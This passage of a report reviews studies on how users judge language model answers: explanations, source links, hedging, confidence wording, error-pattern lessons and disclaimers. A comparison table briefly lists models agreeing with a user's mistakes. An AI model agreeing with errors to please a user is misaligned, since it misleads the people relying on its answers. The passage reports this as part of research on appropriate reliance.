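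The account explains little about what models can do, however. A model can play a great mathematician without being able to prove anything, and the account does not explain why some models can. It also does not predict that models will miscount letters or struggle with rare ciphers. It is most useful for predicting what a model will say to a particular user, and least useful for deciding which tasks to give it.

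### How the explanations compare

The next-word explanation has the best record of predicting errors, but only in McCoy and colleagues' version, which is a claim about which answers are harder for models. It has failed badly as a claim about what models can never do, as has the popular reading of "stochastic parrot". The reasoning-agent explanation now best predicts how hard a problem a model can solve under good conditions, but it is a poor guide to which ordinary tasks will go wrong. It also gives a bad reason for trusting a model's account of itself.

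The table shows what the popular version of each explanation most naturally predicts, and includes the more careful version where it would change the prediction.

| What models do | Next word | Stochastic parrot | Reasoning agent | Playing a character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do worse when the right answer is unlikely text | Predicted | Predicted | Not predicted | No clear prediction |
| Miscount letters when answering directly | Only with knowledge of tokens | Only with knowledge of tokens | Not predicted | No clear prediction |
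| Plan a rhyme before writing the line | Popular version predicts the opposite; careful version allows it | Opposite predicted | Predicted | No clear prediction |
| Prove long-standing conjectures | Popular version predicts the opposite; careful version allows it | Opposite predicted | Predicted | No clear prediction |
| Finish some long jobs but fail some short ones | Partly, if the short ones are rare in text | Failures predicted, successes not | Opposite predicted | No clear prediction |
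| Agree with a user's mistakes | Partly, as a likely reply | Partly, as a likely reply | Opposite predicted if the model knows better | Predicted |

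## What helps users more than an account of the mechanism?

A general explanation of how models work, like those in most of the classroom lessons, gives users the same advice for every answer. Other aids can be specific to an answer, such as a link to a source or a statement of uncertainty, or to a particular kind of task. Some of these help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the gains are modest, and several plausible ones make little difference.

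### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers stood alone, and others came with a paragraph of supporting explanation written by ChatGPT, three links to sources, or both.

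| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′), from group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative figures mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible.

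Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not significant. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = .002).

People answered the most questions correctly (52.6%) when Theta's answers came with sources but no explanation, but this result depends on Theta being wrong half the time. If people accepted answers at the same rates, including both an explanation and sources would lead to the most correct answers once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. A developer with an accurate model therefore has little reason to remove explanations, as long as it also provides sources.

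Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click. Some of this gap may exist because more careful people chose to click. The links were also real and relevant, while links in chatbot answers sometimes aren't.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, so something else about those questions could explain the difference. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction,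 so we can't tell from this experiment whether one would also make people less likely to accept a right answer.

A contradiction is a good sign of an error, but about seven in ten people accepted an answer that the figures beside it disproved. Participants in Park and colleagues' study noticed most of the contradictions planted in a model's reasoning, but the researchers had asked them to look for errors.

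### Saying "I'm not sure"

A model's answer can also include words that signal doubt. In an earlier experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of these answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third group saw no expressions of doubt.

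The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The table uses estimates from their statistical model.

| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
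| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

The hedges made people accept fewer answers, both correct and incorrect. Their ability to tell the two apart stayed about the same with first-person hedges and fell with impersonal ones. One would not expect hedges placed at random to improve it.

Overall, the first-person group still answered more questions correctly than the group that saw no hedges (72.8% compared with 63.9%). The impersonal group got 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement. Caution improves accuracy when half of a system's answers are wrong. Some of the benefit may also have come from checking, because people in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, this group was correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% on wrong answers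 for people who never saw hedges. Kim and colleagues did not test that difference, but it suggests that seeing occasional hedges made people more careful throughout.

A fourth group had no AI system, and nearly all of them searched the internet. They got 74.2% right. With a system this inaccurate, people did at least as well without it as with it, however its answers were worded.

"I'm not sure" presents the system in human terms, but it reduced reliance and didn't make people rate the system as more human. A ban on chatbots saying "I" would rule out the wording that worked best here. Companies may still be reluctant to use it, because people who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system again. They rated their intention at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges.

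### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Hedges should help more if they appear when a model is likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined whether models have the information to hedge this way and whether that information reaches users. They measured a model's confidence from its token probabilities, such as the probability it gave to "C" on a multiple-choice question.

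The researchers then asked people how likely the model's answer was to be right, and compared the two kinds of confidence in two ways:

- The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each kind of confidence matches the model's real accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues sorted answers into bins by confidence and averaged the distance between confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving fuller bins more weight. If someone felt 90% sure of 100 answers and 60 were right, their error would be 0.30.
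- The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The team tested three models with 301 participants, who each judged 40 answers. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for discrimination. People who read the models' usual explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, slightly below the 0.62 that the user in the worked example would score. On the multiple-choice questions, people were also too confident in the models.

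Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might confidently explain an answer to which it gives a low probability. Post-training may reward the detailed explanations that people prefer, and once the model has written an answer, it is most likely to continue with text that supports it. The second reason is a good use of the next-word explanation, because users can learn from it not to treat a confident tone as evidence that an answer is correct. The experiments don't directly support either reason, though.

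Next, the researchers had the models write explanations that began by saying they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. People's confidence closely followed this wording. They were also more confident in long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

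Steyvers and colleagues simulated honest wording by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. However, nobody used a system that matched its words to its confidence throughout. The researchers also chose the cut-off points for "not sure" and "sure" using the same data, although they report that the results did not depend much on the choice. The discrimination score compares people's confidence in right answers with their confidence in wrong ones, so it can't show whether they gained confidence in the right ones or lost it in the wrong ones.

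Matching the wording to the model's confidence let people know which answers were doubtful, but it did not help them find better ones, because few of them knew the subject. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert, as people with medical questions usually can.

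### When a model misjudges itself

Wording that honestly reports a model's confidence helps users only to the extent that the confidence is accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones. Claude models were an exception, with a trend towards better judgement.

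Experience did not fully correct the models' overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues offered them a series of paid tasks, half of which they could solve, and every model kept predicting a success rate above 50% after seeing its own failures. On tasks with many steps, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. These results do not show how current systems would do with Steyvers and colleagues' method, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and a model's stated estimate is a different measure from its token probabilities.

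Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to correct. If the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, a developer can have it label them "somewhat sure" instead. Poor discrimination is harder to fix. When a model's confidence is about the same for right and wrong answers, rewording it can't help users tell them apart. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests, models' confidence had little connection with their accuracy, so showing it to users would not have helped them.

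### Teaching people where a model fails

A lesson can teach people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, instead of flagging single answers. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used software to find patterns in GPT-3.5's mistakes on a large collection of exam questions, then taught users those patterns. People who had the lesson and the model's help answered no more questions correctly than before.

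Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. One possibility was that the model's mistakes had no pattern to teach. To check, they grouped questions by subject or skill and calculated two figures for each group:

coverage = the model's wrong answers in the group / all its wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

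Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, and 30 of these are among 60 questions on converting units. Coverage is 30%, the share of all the errors that fit this pattern. The error ratio is 1, because the model gets 30 of the unit questions wrong and 30 right. A pattern is worth teaching if both figures are high enough, because it then accounts for many mistakes, and teaching it won't lead people to reject many right answers. The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the model must get at least one in three of the questions that fit a pattern wrong.

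In a set of school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which accounted for 37.6% of its mistakes. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. There may therefore be less to teach users about better models' mistakes.

The software was a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues tested whether Mozannar's method could rediscover patterns they already knew about, and its descriptions scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for accuracy. Giving GPT-4o the list of mistakes and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

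Stringham and colleagues also found a fault in the usual measure, which counts the questions that a person and a model get right together. Someone may correctly expect the model to fail on a statistics question but be unable to answer it themselves, so they gain nothing on this measure even if the lesson worked perfectly. The researchers therefore asked people whether they would use the model for each question, and scored them on whether they had correctly predicted its success or failure.

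On this measure, 18 of 20 people improved after the lesson, and the average effect was large (d = 0.88, p = .0009). The lesson covered the same computer-written patterns that Mozannar and colleagues had taught, so even imperfect descriptions seem to have helped. But people saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and there was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. An attempt to recruit people online had produced mostly unusable answers.

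The score combines questions the model got right with those it got wrong, so it doesn't show how the lesson changed reliance on each. The effect also varied by subject. Accuracy at predicting the model rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people matched some questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. A pattern such as "elementary mathematics" is easy to recognise, but a vaguer one can make people worse at choosing when to use a model.

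### Ten answers in place of one

An interface can show a model's randomness instead of describing it, by displaying several answers to the same question. If the answers disagree, the user has a reason to be careful with that particular question.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) compared showing people one answer with showing them several, in a study of 19 people at their university. Each person considered one question with the help of a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, workload or how human the model seemed. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also did not measure whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

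In interviews, many participants said they compared the answers for consistency. One was inclined to trust the model when it gave a single answer, but thought a mixture showed that it had "no idea what it's talking about". Another said that if the main answer was always the same, they wouldn't even check Google. But some participants saw variety as a good sign. One thought the different answers showed how much the model knew, and another found them lifelike.

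Agreement can also mislead. One question was a riddle about which of three women has an elder brother. Keira, the oldest child in her family, and Clarissa, the youngest in hers, both have brothers, while Olive has a sister. The answer is Clarissa. Swoopes and colleagues print a set of ten answers as an example, and eight of them begin by naming Keira. A user who went with the majority would have been wrong, though one who noticed the disagreement would have had good reason to work out the riddle themselves. Comparing several answers can reveal when a model is unsure, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

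### Telling people about a model's limits

The simplest aid is a statement that a system can be wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning on 418 people in the UK. The system classified photographs of moles by whether they were likely to be cancerous, so the results apply only loosely to language models. Before judging 15 of its predictions, one group learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

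Learning about this limit had no lasting effect on people's general trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. People who learned about it did rate individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples, but the effect on how well those ratings matched the system's accuracy depended on how accuracy was measured. People's trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants rated their trust but didn't decide whether to accept or reject predictions, so the study can't show how disclosure affects reliance on correct and incorrect ones.

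Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introductory information they had read. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's ratings and the system's performance, while the information explained about 3%. But the system's accuracy differed between sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given every set the same rating. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves and the information about 5%, which is weaker evidence that people learned from experience.

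Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer for a language model alongside two other aids. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, an entrance exam for American law schools, and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information". A second group saw words highlighted in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. A third saw the model's argument without its final answer, which they had to work out.

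The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from theirs.

| Aid | Right advice taken | Wrong advice taken | Discrimination (d′), from group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

The disclaimer was the only aid that significantly improved Bo and colleagues' main measure, the rate of taking right advice divided by the rate of taking wrong advice (p = .04). This is some evidence against the idea that an aid has to vary with the answer, because the disclaimer was the same every time. A reminder to check could still help people tell right answers from wrong ones if they can do the checking themselves, since checking gives different results for each. For example, someone who rereads an LSAT argument may find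 the flaw in it.

That explanation fits the jars, where there was little to check and the disclaimer did not significantly improve results on the same measure. But chance is also a good explanation. The experiment used only two LSAT questions, and only one of the researchers' 12 comparisons on this measure was significant, counting the three ways they defined reliance for the jars. The researchers also suspect that people would stop noticing a disclaimer they saw every day.

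### Why some aids fail

Highlighting varied from answer to answer but did not significantly improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, probably because it showed uncertainty about words rather than about the answer. A model may split probability between "big" and "large", which lowers the probability of each even though either would be correct. It can also give a high probability to every word of a false sentence. To help, an aid has to vary with whether the answer is right. Random hedges do not, and they too mostly changed how many answers people accepted.

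Leaving out the final answer also failed, but because it made both good and bad advice harder to use. In the jar task, people had to finish the model's calculation to find out what it recommended, and many didn't. The share who moved their estimate at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when the advice was helpful, and from 85% to 57% when it was unhelpful. Discrimination stayed at about 0.3.

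Sources have the best record because they usually support right answers and conflict with wrong ones, and readers need no special knowledge to compare an answer with its source. Even so, most people did not open the links.

None of these experiments included a lesson on how language models work, so the comparison with mechanistic explanations relies on separate studies with different tasks and participants. Combining such a lesson with uncertainty highlights might also work better than either alone. Bo and colleagues told people that the coloured words were uncertain but not that the colours came from the probabilities of individual tokens. Someone who understood next-word prediction might know to ignore a highlighted adjective and look up a highlighted date. The researchers suggest that training could help people interpret such highlights, but they did not test it.
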